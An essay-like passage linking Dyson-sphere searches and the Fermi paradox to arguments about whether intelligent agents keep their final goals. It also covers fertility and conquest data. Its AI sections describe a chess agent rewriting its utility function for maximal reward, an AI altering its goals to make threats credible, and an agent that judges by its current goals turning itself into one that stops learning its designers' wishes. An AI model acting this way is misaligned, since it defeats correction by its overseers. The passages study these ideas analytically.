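A civilization that uses a star's energy has to release it as heat. Astronomers therefore look for the infrared glow of Dyson spheres, which would more likely be swarms of solar collectors than solid shells. Dyson spheres would also dim a star's visible light.

Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, study 19,617 galaxies and conclude that at most about 0.016% of nearby galaxies turn 21% or more of a Milky Way's worth of starlight into heat at around room temperature. To be cautious, they count all the relevant infrared light as possible waste heat, even though stars and dust produce much of it, so they can set limits but cannot identify a civilization. They also remove galaxies whose colours suggest intense star formation or an active black hole. This could exclude a real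 civilization, but keeping those galaxies barely changes the limits.

The fifth paper of *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, from August 2026, studies 129 galaxies in more detail. It models the stars, dust and black hole in each, using light from the ultraviolet to the infrared, and checks whether adding swarms to the model explains the measurements better. The researchers tested the method on 1,419 simulated cases, most of which contained artificial swarms. In galaxies that form few new stars, the method could detect swarms that captured as little as 4–5% of the starlight. None of the 129 galaxies showed signs of a swarm. Because the sample is small, the result only shows that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have swarms capturing a quarter of their starlight.

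*The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) describes seven small stars with unexplained infrared light that could have come from partly built Dyson spheres. Astronomers had picked them out of about five million stars. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, examined two of them with the James Webb Space Telescope and found that the extra light came from a distant galaxy almost directly behind each star.

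These searches detect warm swarms much better than cold ones. *Slysh haloes* (2026) argues that a civilization trying to get the most computing from limited energy would release its waste heat at very low temperatures. Astronomers would have to look for it at submillimetre wavelengths, which are longer than those the infrared surveys use. This would apply to Ćirković's City-State, which keeps its computers cold. An earlier search of about three million galaxies found no very cold waste heat, but it could detect only galaxies whose starlight was completely enclosed.

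Swarms might also be short-lived. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) points out that if they soon break up, existing limits are consistent with nearly every star having hosted one at some time. It proposes looking for their microscopic debris in lunar soil. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* notes that the lack of waste heat is evidence against conspicuous galaxy-wide civilizations but doesn't rule out machines that spread quietly.

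### Why silence can't reveal the motive

Let $N$ be the number of civilizations that have arisen where we could see their work. Let $s$ be the fraction that survive long enough to expand, $w$ the fraction of those that choose to, and $v$ the fraction of the expanders that we would notice. The expected number of visible expanders is

$$E = N\,s\,w\,v$$

If they arise independently, the chance of seeing none is about $e^{-E}$. A silent sky therefore tells us that $E$ is probably small, but not which factor makes it small. In each of these invented cases, $E$ is 0.1 and the chance of silence is about 90%:

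| What keeps the sky silent | $N$ | $s$ | $w$ | $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilizations hardly ever arise | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Almost all destroy themselves | 1,000,000 | $10^{-7}$ | 1 | 1 |
| Almost all choose to stay at home | 1,000,000 | 1 | $10^{-7}$ | 1 |
| Almost all expand unnoticed | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 | $10^{-7}$ |

The silence alone is no reason to prefer one row to another. Rarity has an advantage because nobody knows how often life begins, even to within many powers of ten, and a very low rate would need no further explanation. It is much harder to explain why 9,999,999 civilizations in 10 million would make the same choice. But a defender of restraint could reasonably reject this comparison if they had independent evidence that intelligent beings converge on one outlook.

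Even a tiny $w$ would not show that any civilization had outgrown an inherited urge to expand. Civilizations might stay at home because the journey took too long, because they had signed a treaty, or because a stronger neighbour stopped them. Discovering life on many planets would make a large $N$ more plausible, but would not rule out these explanations. Better evidence would be an ancient civilization that could travel between stars but lived around only one, with only empty systems nearby, though astronomers would still have to find out why it had stayed.

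## Whether an agent keeps its final goals as it grows more capable

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and final goals can exist. It doesn't settle whether an agent that starts out wanting to expand will still want to after a million years of learning and improving itself.

Omohundro and Bostrom expect that it usually would, because of an argument for goal preservation. Suppose a machine wants as many paperclips as possible and could rewrite itself to want staples instead. It expects to make 100 paperclips if it keeps its goal and 10 if it changes it. The changed machine would also make thousands of staples, but they count for nothing because, as Häggström also argues, its present goal is the only standard it has for judging the change. In general, an agent with utility function $U_{\text{now}}$ gains from changing it only if

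$$E[U_{\text{now}} \mid \text{change}] > E[U_{\text{now}} \mid \text{keep}]$$

Since 10 is less than 100, the machine keeps its goal.

Yudkowsky's example is a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi opposes killing and knows he would kill if he took the pill, so he refuses it. Telling him that he wouldn't mind afterwards would not persuade him.

The argument works only if the agent can foresee what the change would do. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply to the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, states that an agent fixated on maximizing its utility function will never choose to alter it, provided it is intelligent enough to predict the alteration. Greater intelligence should therefore make final goals more stable, though Bostrom expects an intelligent agent to change its instrumental goals routinely as it learns.

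He considers goal preservation even more basic than survival, at least for software. A program that expects an exact copy to carry on its work may lose little if someone deletes it. If it survives with a different goal, there may be nothing left to pursue the original one.

A civilization that wanted as many stars as possible would refuse a cure for that desire, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. If it suspected that studying its own evolution would remove the desire, it would have a reason to avoid studying it.

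An agent might also foresee the change and be unable to prevent it. *Terminal goal vs Intelligence*, an online thought experiment, imagines an agent that wants to make cups but knows that from New Year's Day it will want to make paperclips. The only thing it can do is start a paperclip factory. The post suggests that an intelligent agent would start at once because it knows what it will want. But an agent that wants only cups has no reason to start early, since the factory makes no cups. One commenter thought the agent would give up its future ability to make paperclips in exchange for a few more cups.

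By the same reasoning, a civilization that expected to lose interest in expanding into space within a century would have a reason to launch its probes before then, with its current goals built into them. If premise 4 is true, a civilization that foresees this could therefore expand sooner.

### What the argument assumes about the agent

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into theorems and found that it holds only for agents that evaluate the future in a particular way. Their example is a machine that plays chess by typing its moves and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. What it does depends on how it was built:

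| Agent | Goal it uses to judge the future | Does it foresee that a changed self would act differently? | Response to the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | It makes no difference | Types the command |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | No | Doesn't care either way |
| Realistic | The one it has now | Yes | Keeps its goal |

The hedonistic agent wants its future self to be satisfied. If it multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, a perfect score at every step is worth a total of $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9. No chess game can be worth more, so the agent types the command and no longer needs to win.

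The ignorant agent assumes it will go on playing well whatever happens to its code, so it is indifferent to changing its goal and may wreck itself by accident. The realistic agent foresees that a successor content with any position would play badly, and it judges this a loss by its present goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts out acting optimally will keep choosing actions that are optimal by its original goal. It may still rewrite its code to run faster.

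The proof assumes that the agent knows what each change to itself would do. It also doesn't rule out other ways of cheating, such as tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins.

A hedonistic species, one that judged the future by how satisfied its members would be, could give up expansion by editing their brains until one planet pleased them as much as a galaxy. This would take no insight into where the urge to expand came from, though from a distance it might look like wise renunciation. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Häggström suggest that when a machine manipulates its own measure of success, its final goal had always been a high score and observers had misjudged it. On that reading, the species' final goal had always been contentment, and territory was only a means to it.

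### Bostrom's exceptions

Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals.

One case involves signalling. If others can inspect an agent's goals, they may refuse to deal with it unless they approve of those goals, so the agent may do better by adopting a goal such as keeping its word. Others may also care about the agent's goals for their own sake. Suppose powerful neighbours disliked a species' love of conquest and offered the species ten stars to give it up. If the species expected to conquer only three, it would gain more territory by accepting. In both cases the agent passes the test in the formula, because changing its goal serves the goal it has now.

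Storage can also matter. Let $p$ be the chance that some part of a utility function will ever affect a decision, $g$ the gain from having it if it does, and $c$ the cost of storing it. The agent should delete that part if

$$c > p\,g$$

For example, a civilization might have detailed preferences about galaxies that the expansion of the universe has since carried out of reach. It could delete those preferences to save memory and behave exactly as before. Such deletions wouldn't weaken a civilization's drive to expand, because an agent has no reason to delete a preference that still guides most of its decisions.

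The remaining exception is a final goal about one's own goals. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants to become motivated by compassion. A species might likewise have a final goal of being free of any motive it had merely inherited. If it then learned that its urge to expand came from natural selection, it would have a reason to remove the urge, and premise 4 would be true of that species. But that reason would come from a goal it already had. A species that was proud of its ancestry could learn the same facts and value the urge more.

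### Rewriting a goal to win trust

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström use the signalling exception to challenge the orthogonality thesis. They describe a game between an AI and a woman called Alice, who can be nice or mean to it. The AI promises to reward her for being nice.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the AI makes 100 paperclips if Alice is nice and 40 if she is mean, and keeping its promise to reward her for being nice would reduce its total by 20. Once Alice has been nice, the AI does better by breaking its promise, because it ends up with 100 paperclips instead of 80. Alice foresees this and is mean, so the AI makes only 40.

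Now suppose the AI visibly rewrites its utility function so that breaking a promise is as bad as losing 50 paperclips. Breaking the promise would then score 50 and keeping it 80. Alice can see this, so she is nice, and the AI makes 80 paperclips. This is twice as many as before, so the AI does better even by its original goal. The same method makes threats believable. An AI could also give itself a strong dislike of giving in to blackmail, which would discourage blackmailers.

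An AI that will need people's trust again can sometimes earn it through a good reputation, without changing its goals. Miller and colleagues think reputation works less well for a machine that can rewrite itself. Such a machine has less to lose by cheating, because it could then win back trust by visibly changing its goals.

How much an AI changes its goals depends on how many other agents are about as powerful as it is. If it is by far the most powerful, it has nobody to reassure and can keep any goal. If there are a few other powerful agents, it will probably make some changes. If it has many equals, and any agent that does slightly worse than the rest dies out, it may give up nearly all of its original goal for one that helps it bargain and survive. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximizer that first gives equal weight to paperclips and its programmers' wishes, then a third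 each to paperclips, the programmers' wishes and the flourishing of humanity. After meeting thousands of rivals, it hardly cares about paperclips.

A more intelligent AI would be better at finding such changes, so in these environments its final goals depend partly on its intelligence. This counts against the strong orthogonality thesis, which is meant to hold in every environment, but not against the weak one, because a paperclip maximizer without rivals would have no reason to change its goal.

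In a crowded galaxy, an expansionist might come to respect its neighbours' borders for their own sake, because the neighbours would otherwise attack it. It would have no such reason to lose interest in empty stars. The AI in the story consumes nearby galaxies after learning to care about humanity.

Civilizations around different stars would also find it difficult to establish trust. A civilization inspecting another's goals from ten light years away would see them as they were ten years earlier, and it would have to be sure it was seeing the whole mind. Rivals might prefer arrangements that don't depend on anyone's goals, such as guards at the border.

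### The timing problem

A more basic objection is that a rational agent may not need to preserve its goals at all. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) distinguish means-rationality, adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing those ends for good reasons. Bostrom allows an intelligent agent to have almost any ends, so his argument can appeal only to means-rationality. Southan and colleagues argue that an agent doesn't violate means-rationality by abandoning a goal.

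A critic on the forum LessWrong gives a simplified version of an example from Southan and colleagues. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. She paints all day and doesn't press it. The next morning she no longer wants the wall to be blue, so she stops. She worked towards the goal while she had it, so according to Southan and colleagues, she never failed to take the means to a goal that she had at the time.

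The critic replies that Marian was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall and knew she wouldn't get one without pressing it. Southan and colleagues anticipate this objection. They answer that an agent who abandons a goal doesn't fail at it while still holding it, and that by the time the failure comes, the goal is no longer the agent's own. But the critic is accusing Marian of irrationality, not failure, which can result from bad luck alone. While she still wanted the result, she neglected a step that she knew was necessary.

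This reply seems right about Marian. She wants a blue wall, and the wall's colour doesn't depend on how she will feel about it on the second day. Andreou (2023) discusses an idea from the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum that suggests another reply. On his view, someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. A writer who keeps putting off her book for one more day may do nothing unreasonable on any given day and still be unreasonable to waste a decade that way. If Tenenbaum is right, Marian's two days could be irrational together even if neither was irrational alone.

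The timing problem is more convincing for a different kind of goal. In the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan considers Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. She drops the goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. A commenter counts this as a failure, judged by the goal she had on Monday, but Southan disagrees because she no longer had that goal on Tuesday.

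The answer depends on what Ronya wanted. If on Monday she wanted never to refuse cake, she wanted something she was likely to fail at. If she just liked cake, she lost nothing when she stopped liking it. Few people would take a pill to make sure they still liked cake at 80.

Another commenter put the difference into symbols. Let $s_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$, $V_t$ the values the agent will have then, and $V_0$ the values it has when it decides. An agent could maximize the expected value of either

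$$\sum_t V_0(s_t) \quad \text{or} \quad \sum_t V_t(s_t)$$

An agent that uses $V_0$ throughout will guard its values, as Gandhi does. Like the hedonistic chess player, an agent that uses $V_t$ would want to switch to values that are easy to satisfy. Southan denies that the argument depends on hedonistic agents, and says it doesn't predict that any agent will change its goals. He also accepts that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and that AI systems might preserve their goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality.

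An agent can still have a goal without wanting to keep it. Gallow's finding that an agent with random desires will tend to keep them is also about an agent that judges the future by its present desires. A species that wants the galaxy to be full of its descendants will resist losing that desire, much as Marian should have pressed the button, but a species that merely feels an urge to move on may let the urge fade.

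Inherited drives often seem more like a taste for cake than a plan for a wall. This supports premise 4 a little, because it removes one reason to expect an agent to resist losing them. But it doesn't explain why learning about evolution would weaken these drives.

### When the goal no longer fits the world

An agent's goals can also change without the agent choosing to change them. Developers can retrain an AI. If there are moral truths, an agent might discover them and be motivated by them. It might also learn that the things it wanted don't exist.

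De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, says an agent faces an ontological crisis when it changes its ontology, or model of what exists, but its goal is defined in terms of the old one. His example is an agent that learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them. The agent can't use its old goal to judge the change, because that goal isn't defined for states of the new model.

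De Blanc proposes translating the goal. For each state $s$ of the new model, the agent works out which old states $s'$ it most resembles and gives each a probability $\phi(s' \mid s)$. It then averages their old utilities:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{s'} \phi(s' \mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(s')$$

Two states are similar if they give the agent similar observations and respond similarly to its actions. De Blanc's program searches for translations between the two models, in both directions, that can be used to predict each model's behaviour from the other's as accurately as possible.

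He tried this on an agent whose model of the world is a corridor four squares long and whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can detect either end, but the squares between look the same. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The program matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, and the second and fourth squares with the old second and third. It split the new middle square about evenly between those two old squares. The right-hand end kept its utility of 1 and every other square got 0, so the agent should still go to the right-hand end. If the old goal had instead valued the four squares at 0, 1, 2 and 3, the five new ones would be worth 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3.

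De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it would take too much computation for large models. His search also found different translations depending on where it started, and he reports the best of ten runs. Two colonies that began with the same goal might therefore translate it differently and end up with different goals.

Suppose a species wants as much territory as possible and discovers that space isn't fundamental. Distance is only a rough summary of how strongly some more basic elements are connected. The species' goal was defined in cubic light years, which no longer appear in the deepest equations. But the new theory still has to predict that ships take years to reach the next star and that a settled planet looks the same as it did before. De Blanc's method would find states in the new theory that match "holding that star" well, and the species would carry on much as before. This supports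 the earlier suggestion that a goal of more space, matter and energy would survive most discoveries.

The difficult cases involve things the old picture never included. Suppose the new physics lets the species make a sealed region in a laboratory that is as roomy inside as a galaxy. The old goal was too imprecise to settle whether that counts as territory, just as the four-square model had no separate place for the fifth square. If it counts, the species can have all the territory it wants without leaving home, so a discovery in physics could end its expansion even if it understood its motives no better than before. Otherwise, the probes keep flying.

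An agent can avoid the crisis by wanting only certain sensory inputs, as AIXI does with its reward signal, because those inputs stay the same when its model of the world changes. But de Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers usually want an agent to change the world, not just the signal. For example, a species that wanted only to see conquered worlds could satisfy that goal by watching films of them instead of conquering any.

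### Whether reflection makes goals simpler

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that increasing intelligence may simplify an agent's goals. Better theories often replace many separate rules with a few general ones, as when Newton explained falling apples and orbiting planets by the same law. Ngo expects more intelligent minds to compress their beliefs about the world in this way, and he assumes they will tend to compress their goals too. At the extreme, a mind might want something as simple as filling the universe with copies of one tiny pattern.

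One reader objected that an agent's goal is separate from its picture of the world. When that picture changes, the reader argued, the agent restates its old goal in the new terms as faithfully as it can and has no reason to simplify it. Ngo replied that minds don't separate beliefs from goals so cleanly. In people, wanting something often seems much like a deep-rooted belief that it would be good, so whatever simplifies their beliefs may simplify their goals too.

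Others doubted that intelligent minds are simpler overall. A leading mathematician may understand calculus more compactly than a student does, but also understands a lot of mathematics that the student has never met. Similarly, a dog seems to want more kinds of things than a single-celled organism does, and a human more than a dog. Comparing species doesn't show what happens to one mind as it learns, but one reader reported that growing wiser had always made him more aware of how complicated his values were. The pressure towards simplicity that Ngo describes may be real and still be outweighed by the growing number of things that a mind can care about.

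If an agent revises its final goals by looking for what they have in common, it won't necessarily become more restrained. A territorial species might start out wanting several things, such as fertile valleys, islands for its children and the land where its ancestors are buried. It might decide that what these have in common is space and start wanting as much space as possible, which would make it more expansionist than evolution had made it. Or it might decide that it wanted them all for safety, and stop expanding once it felt safe.

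The discovery that space isn't fundamental could change the species' goal further. If "volume" takes pages to define in the new theory and "energy" takes a line, the species might gradually come to pursue energy instead, though it would still want the stars.

A realistic agent that noticed its goal being replaced with a simpler one would have a reason to stop the change, for instance by keeping a record of its original goal and checking new versions against it. But the change is hard to notice, because it may feel to the agent the same as finally understanding what the goal was.

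### Goals that were never settled

All this assumes that the agent starts with a definite goal. Like Häggström, Bostrom suspects that human goals often drift because people don't know precisely what they want. Heylighen objects that scenarios about instrumental convergence usually involve an agent with one overriding goal, whereas the values in human writing are too numerous and varied to reduce to a single utility function.

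*Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid* describes how people might reason with such values. On this account, human desires come from instincts, which don't automatically fit together. People can have desires both for and against the same thing, depending on how they think about it. Ethical reasoning consists of weighing these desires, and it can't invent a wholly new one. If someone says it is ethical to buy bananas and paint them purple, nobody will be moved unless the reason appeals to something they already want.

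An agent with several desires can still have stable goals. Suppose a species wants both territory and peace, and an expedition would gain it 5 units of territory but lose it 4 units of peace. The species will go if it values a unit of each equally, but will stay if it values peace one and a half times as much, because the loss then outweighs the gain by 6 to 5. A species with a fixed exchange rate between the two has, in effect, a single utility function, and it will defend that rate for the same reason that the paperclip maximizer defends its goal.

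If the species has never settled how much peace it would trade for territory, the argument for goal preservation does not apply to that trade-off, because there is no definite preference to preserve. The species can choose peace without betraying its earlier goals, but it could also choose territory. The choice may depend on which considerations it meets first, or on which of its members win the argument. Reflection is most likely to end expansion in this case, and learning about evolution might be enough to make the species choose peace, especially if it already distrusted its instincts.

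A new theory of space could affect a species like this more than it would affect a precise maximizer. Its goal of "territory" may have combined room, safety, status and adventure, because all four came with land on its home planet. If new physics provided room without travel, the species would have to find out which of these it had cared about. It could stay at home if it had mainly wanted room, but would still travel if it had mainly wanted adventure.

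### How capability can fix a goal in place

A machine with one precise goal will probably keep it if the goal would still make sense under new physics, the machine foresees the effects of changing itself, and it has no rivals to reassure. A machine that judges the future by how satisfied it will be will probably change its goals as soon as it can. Evolved beings are also likely to change theirs, at least for a while, because their desires conflict, they need the trust of others around them, and they don't know exactly what they want. None of these causes reliably leads to goals that favor expansion less.

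Greater capability can then stop goals from changing. A civilization that learns to edit minds and build faithful successors can make its current goals much harder to revise. Everitt and colleagues describe a version of this problem for AI, in which designers build an agent whose utility function changes as it learns more about what they want. If the agent judges the future realistically, using its current utility function, it will want to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns.

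The outcome for an expansionist species may therefore depend on whether it examines its urge to expand before or after it learns to keep its goals from changing. A species that learns this within a few centuries of building its first computers may still want to conquer when it fixes its goals, whereas one that first spends 100,000 years arguing about its motives may settle on goals quite different from those evolution gave it.

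## What human behaviour shows about overriding inherited drives

Humans are the only animals known to have worked out how evolution shaped them, so they are the only available test of premises 3 and 4. If learning where a want came from tends to remove it, some inherited human motive should have weakened once people understood evolution. The drive to reproduce is the obvious one to check, because natural selection depends directly on reproduction.

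### Falling birth rates

United Nations figures put the world average at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself. IFFS Lens, an atlas built on UN data, shows no country below that level in 1950 and 130 of 237 countries and areas below it in 2023. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024*, its latest full edition, gives an 80% chance that the world's population will peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier. United Nations (2024) projections put the peak at around 10.3 billion people in the mid-2080s.

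The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect it much sooner. Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that they think the world is already below replacement and its population will peak in 2056. They leave the exact year of the crossing open. According to *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*, the estimates differ by only a few hundredths of a child per woman, which may be less than the error in the statistics.

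Low fertility is weaker evidence than it seems that humans have overridden their strongest inherited drive. People inherited desires for sex, for status and for children to look after, and few of them also want to spread their genes. Contraception lets couples have sex without having children, a small family leaves more time and money for pursuing status, and one or two children may satisfy the desire to raise them. Low fertility could then be what Ćirković called "new means toward old ends".

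One evolutionary theory is that parents who have fewer children leave more descendants, because they can invest more in each child. Kanazawa (2014), in *Intelligence and childlessness*, describes a Dutch test of this theory. Children from smaller families made more desirable partners but had fewer children themselves, so their parents had fewer grandchildren. People are leaving fewer descendants than they could, but they may still want some of what their ancestors wanted. Kolk and Barclay (2019), in *Cognitive ability and fertility among Swedish men born 1951–1967*, point out that people in rich countries say they want more children than they have.

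The timing also counts against premise 4. French birth rates began to fall in the late eighteenth century, decades before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, so the couples who first limited their families knew nothing about natural selection. Darwin had worked out the theory before he married in 1839 and still had ten children, but he had no reliable contraception, so his family is weak evidence.

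### Do more intelligent people have fewer children?

If more intelligent people tended to override the urge to reproduce, they should have smaller families. *A systematic review of the state of literature* (Reeve, Heeney and Woodley of Menie, 2018) found a link between higher intelligence and smaller families, but studies of whole populations of men in Sweden and Norway suggest the opposite (the Norwegian study is Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2023, *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability*).

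| Study | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reeve and colleagues | 17 datasets | Correlation of −0.11 between intelligence and number of children, stronger in women |
| Kanazawa | Britons born in one week of 1958 | Each extra 15 IQ points lowers women's odds of ever having a child by 21–25%, with no clear effect in men |
| Kolk and Barclay | 779,146 Swedish men | 1.41 children in the lowest-scoring group, 1.87–1.89 in the groups above the median |
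| Bratsberg and Rogeberg | 953,692 Norwegian men | Small positive link, stable across birth years |

A correlation of −0.11 means that differences in intelligence account for only about 1% of the variation in family size. Reeve and colleagues also frame their review around the fear that intelligence is declining because less intelligent people have more children. The Scandinavian results cast doubt on that framing.

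Kolk and Barclay think many earlier studies were biased. Surveys and school samples tend to miss people with low ability, and researchers often counted children before their subjects had finished having them. Before 30, Swedish men with low scores have about twice as many children as men with the highest scores, but the high scorers later overtake them.

Their own data came from the tests that Sweden gave to nearly all young men before military service. They also compared brothers, which removes the influence of shared factors such as parental income. Compared with a brother of median ability, men in the lowest group had 0.56 fewer children and men in the highest group had 0.09 more. Intelligence made almost no difference above the median. Most of the gap was at the bottom of the scale, where men were about twice as likely to remain childless.

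Kolk and Barclay suggest that more able men have more money and find partners more easily, so more of them get the two or three children that most people want. We would expect this if intelligence helps people satisfy their inherited desires without changing them, so it doesn't show that intelligence strengthens the wish for children.

In the Norwegian data, the fall in fertility had little to do with ability. Men born in 1950 had an average of 1.9 children by age 40, compared with 1.5 for men born in 1981, and Bratsberg and Rogeberg found declines of similar size across the ability groups.

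Neither register covers women, for whom other studies report a more negative link. The British data cover both sexes and also record whether people wanted children. At age 23, an extra 15 IQ points was associated with 35% lower odds of wanting children among women and 27% lower odds among men. Of the findings in these studies, this comes closest to measuring premise 4. However, the link was no longer statistically significant in either sex once Kanazawa controlled for education, earnings, religiosity and family background.

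The link with women's actual childlessness did remain after those controls. It disappeared when Kanazawa replaced earnings at 23 with average lifetime earnings, but he thinks this is because women without children have more time for their careers. It is hard to see why insight into evolution would leave women childless but have no effect on men. A conflict between motherhood and work seems a more natural explanation, though Kanazawa doubts it because education and early earnings don't account for the result.

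### Kanazawa's hypothesis about new values

Kanazawa's general theory would predict these results. He argues that the human brain is adapted to the African savanna of the distant past, so it has trouble with things that didn't exist there, and that general intelligence evolved to solve problems that were new in evolutionary terms. He concludes that more intelligent people will more readily adopt values that our ancestors didn't have.

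He offers atheism, left-wing politics and staying up late as examples. The differences are modest. In one American dataset, young adults who called themselves "not at all religious" had an average IQ of 103, against 97 for the "very religious", as Memory Key's *Intelligent people have 'unnatural' preferences and values* reports. The IQ scores came from a picture vocabulary test, according to National Geographic's *Liberals, Atheists Are More Highly Evolved?*

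In *Evolutionary psychology and intelligence research cannot be integrated*, Penke, Borsboom and colleagues reject both the claim that general intelligence is a specialised adaptation and the claim that it is adapted to novelty. They compare intelligence to running. Humans evolved to walk on two legs, but that doesn't explain why some people run faster than others. Similarly, an explanation of why humans are intelligent needn't explain why some people score higher on intelligence tests than others.

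The theory also implies that intelligence shouldn't help much with problems our ancestors faced regularly. *General intelligence predicts reasoning ability even for evolutionarily familiar content* (Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues, 2011) tested this on 112 students aged 16 to 18. The students had to decide which cards to turn over to see whether someone had broken a rule. Some rules were arbitrary, such as one that diet soda must come in a purple container. Others concerned two problems our ancestors faced, physical danger and cheaters who take a benefit without giving what they owe in return. Intelligence correlated with accuracy at 0.25 for the arbitrary rules, 0.36 for danger and 0.44 for cheating. The correlation for arbitrary rules may be lower only because that measure was less reliable, but the theory predicts that it should be the highest.

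A deeper problem is that the theory doesn't settle what counts as new. Kanazawa's 2010 paper, *Why liberals and atheists are more intelligent*, lists valuing children among the familiar values, on which intelligence may have no effect. In 2014 he classed voluntary childlessness as a new value and predicted that intelligent people would prefer it. But intelligence can't make people more likely to want no children without making them less likely to want children. Times Higher Education's review of his book *The Intelligence Paradox* criticises its vague concepts and its use of weak associations picked from surveys with over 2,000 variables.

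The same vagueness would affect any prediction about space. Giving up expansion might count as a new value, but so might settling Mars, which our ancestors on the savanna never considered. Kanazawa also does not think that new values are wiser, and his other examples of what intelligent people take up include binge drinking.

### Whether education changes what people want

Educated people differ from others in religion, politics and family size, but many would have differed without the education. Among the British women, the link between education and childlessness disappeared once Kanazawa controlled for childhood intelligence. This suggests that the link arose more from which women went further in school than from any effect of schooling on them.

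Statistical controls can't fully separate sorting from change. A man who gets a degree despite a low test score may be unusually determined, so comparing him with other graduates mixes the effects of determination and intelligence. Bratsberg and Rogeberg therefore say that a credible causal claim needs a reform or other outside influence that affects only education or only ability.

Laws that raise the school-leaving age come close to an experiment on the effects of education, because they keep pupils in school who would otherwise have left. Daniel Hungerman used Canadian laws of this kind in *The Effect of Education on Religion* (2014) and estimated that an extra year of school made people about 4 percentage points less likely to identify with any religion later in life. *Education and Fertility* (Monstad, Propper and Salvanes, 2008) studied a Norwegian reform and found that women who had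 to stay in school longer had their first child later, but were no more likely to remain childless or to have fewer children.

So education probably does change some convictions, as Aaronson's argument about moral progress requires. Extra schooling weakened people's attachment to a religion but left the number of children they had about the same. This contrast fits the earlier distinction between losing a belief and losing a want, though two reforms are too few to generalise from.

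### Territorial conquest since 1945

Conquest resembles expansion into space more closely than having children does. Since 1945, states have rarely taken over other states entirely. The European powers gave up nearly all their colonies, and when Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition drove it out within seven months. This change is better evidence than Ćirković's count of empires and city-states, because many of the same countries that once conquered others stopped doing so.

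In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), the political scientist Dan Altman found that attempts to seize *parts* of countries remained far more common than scholars had thought. Attackers increasingly chose places with few inhabitants and no garrison, where a seizure was less likely to start a war. This suggests that leaders still want land but are restrained by deterrence, since leaders who had lost the desire would pass up land even when they could take it safely. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 with very little fighting, and in 2022 it launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine and claimed four more regions.

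Conquest has also become less profitable. A king who captured farmland got most of what made it valuable, but software engineers may leave a city that an army captures. West Germany and Japan grew rich after losing a great deal of territory. Nuclear weapons made war between the great powers potentially suicidal, and colonial peoples made foreign rule expensive by resisting it.

Some of the change was moral. Many people in the colonial powers came to think that empire was wrong, and the UN Charter forbids the use of force against another state's territory. But these changes were responses to two world wars and to the demands of colonised people. Evolutionary theory had sometimes encouraged conquest. Shortly before the First World War, the German general Friedrich von Bernhardi defended war as "a biological necessity" that allowed the strong to replace the weak. He believed he understood the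 origin of the struggle for territory and took this as a reason to continue it.

For lifeless planets, where nobody would fight back or suffer, the nearest human parallels are the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which froze territorial claims, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bars nations from claiming the Moon. These show that rivals can agree to leave empty places unclaimed. But they agreed when neither place was worth much to them and each had reason to fear that another would get there first.

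### Whether high-fertility groups would reverse the decline

Low fertility may not last, because the people who have the most children contribute most to the next generation. Kanazawa cites evidence that fertility is partly heritable, and religious communities can also pass on a preference for large families by teaching it.

Suppose 1% of a population belongs to a group that doubles every generation, while everyone else shrinks by a quarter. The total population falls for four generations, to about 47% of its original size. By the fifth generation the growing group is the majority, and by the seventh the population is larger than it was at the start. With 30-year generations, the decline and recovery would take about two centuries. The UN's projections stop in 2100, too early to show such a recovery.

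Like the expansionists in the toy population, the group would stop growing if half of each generation gave up its ways. It might also change as it grew, since a way of life that suits a small farming community may not suit half of a country's population.

Contraception also changes what selection favours. When sex usually led to children, a desire for sex was enough to produce them. Now people who want children for their own sake leave more descendants than people who only want sex, so selection may gradually strengthen the desire for children, which mattered less before contraception. A species could therefore go through a period of low fertility and come out of it wanting descendants more directly than before. It would not necessarily want to settle other planets as well. The Amish, for example, have large families but show no interest in space travel.

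### From humans to far more capable minds

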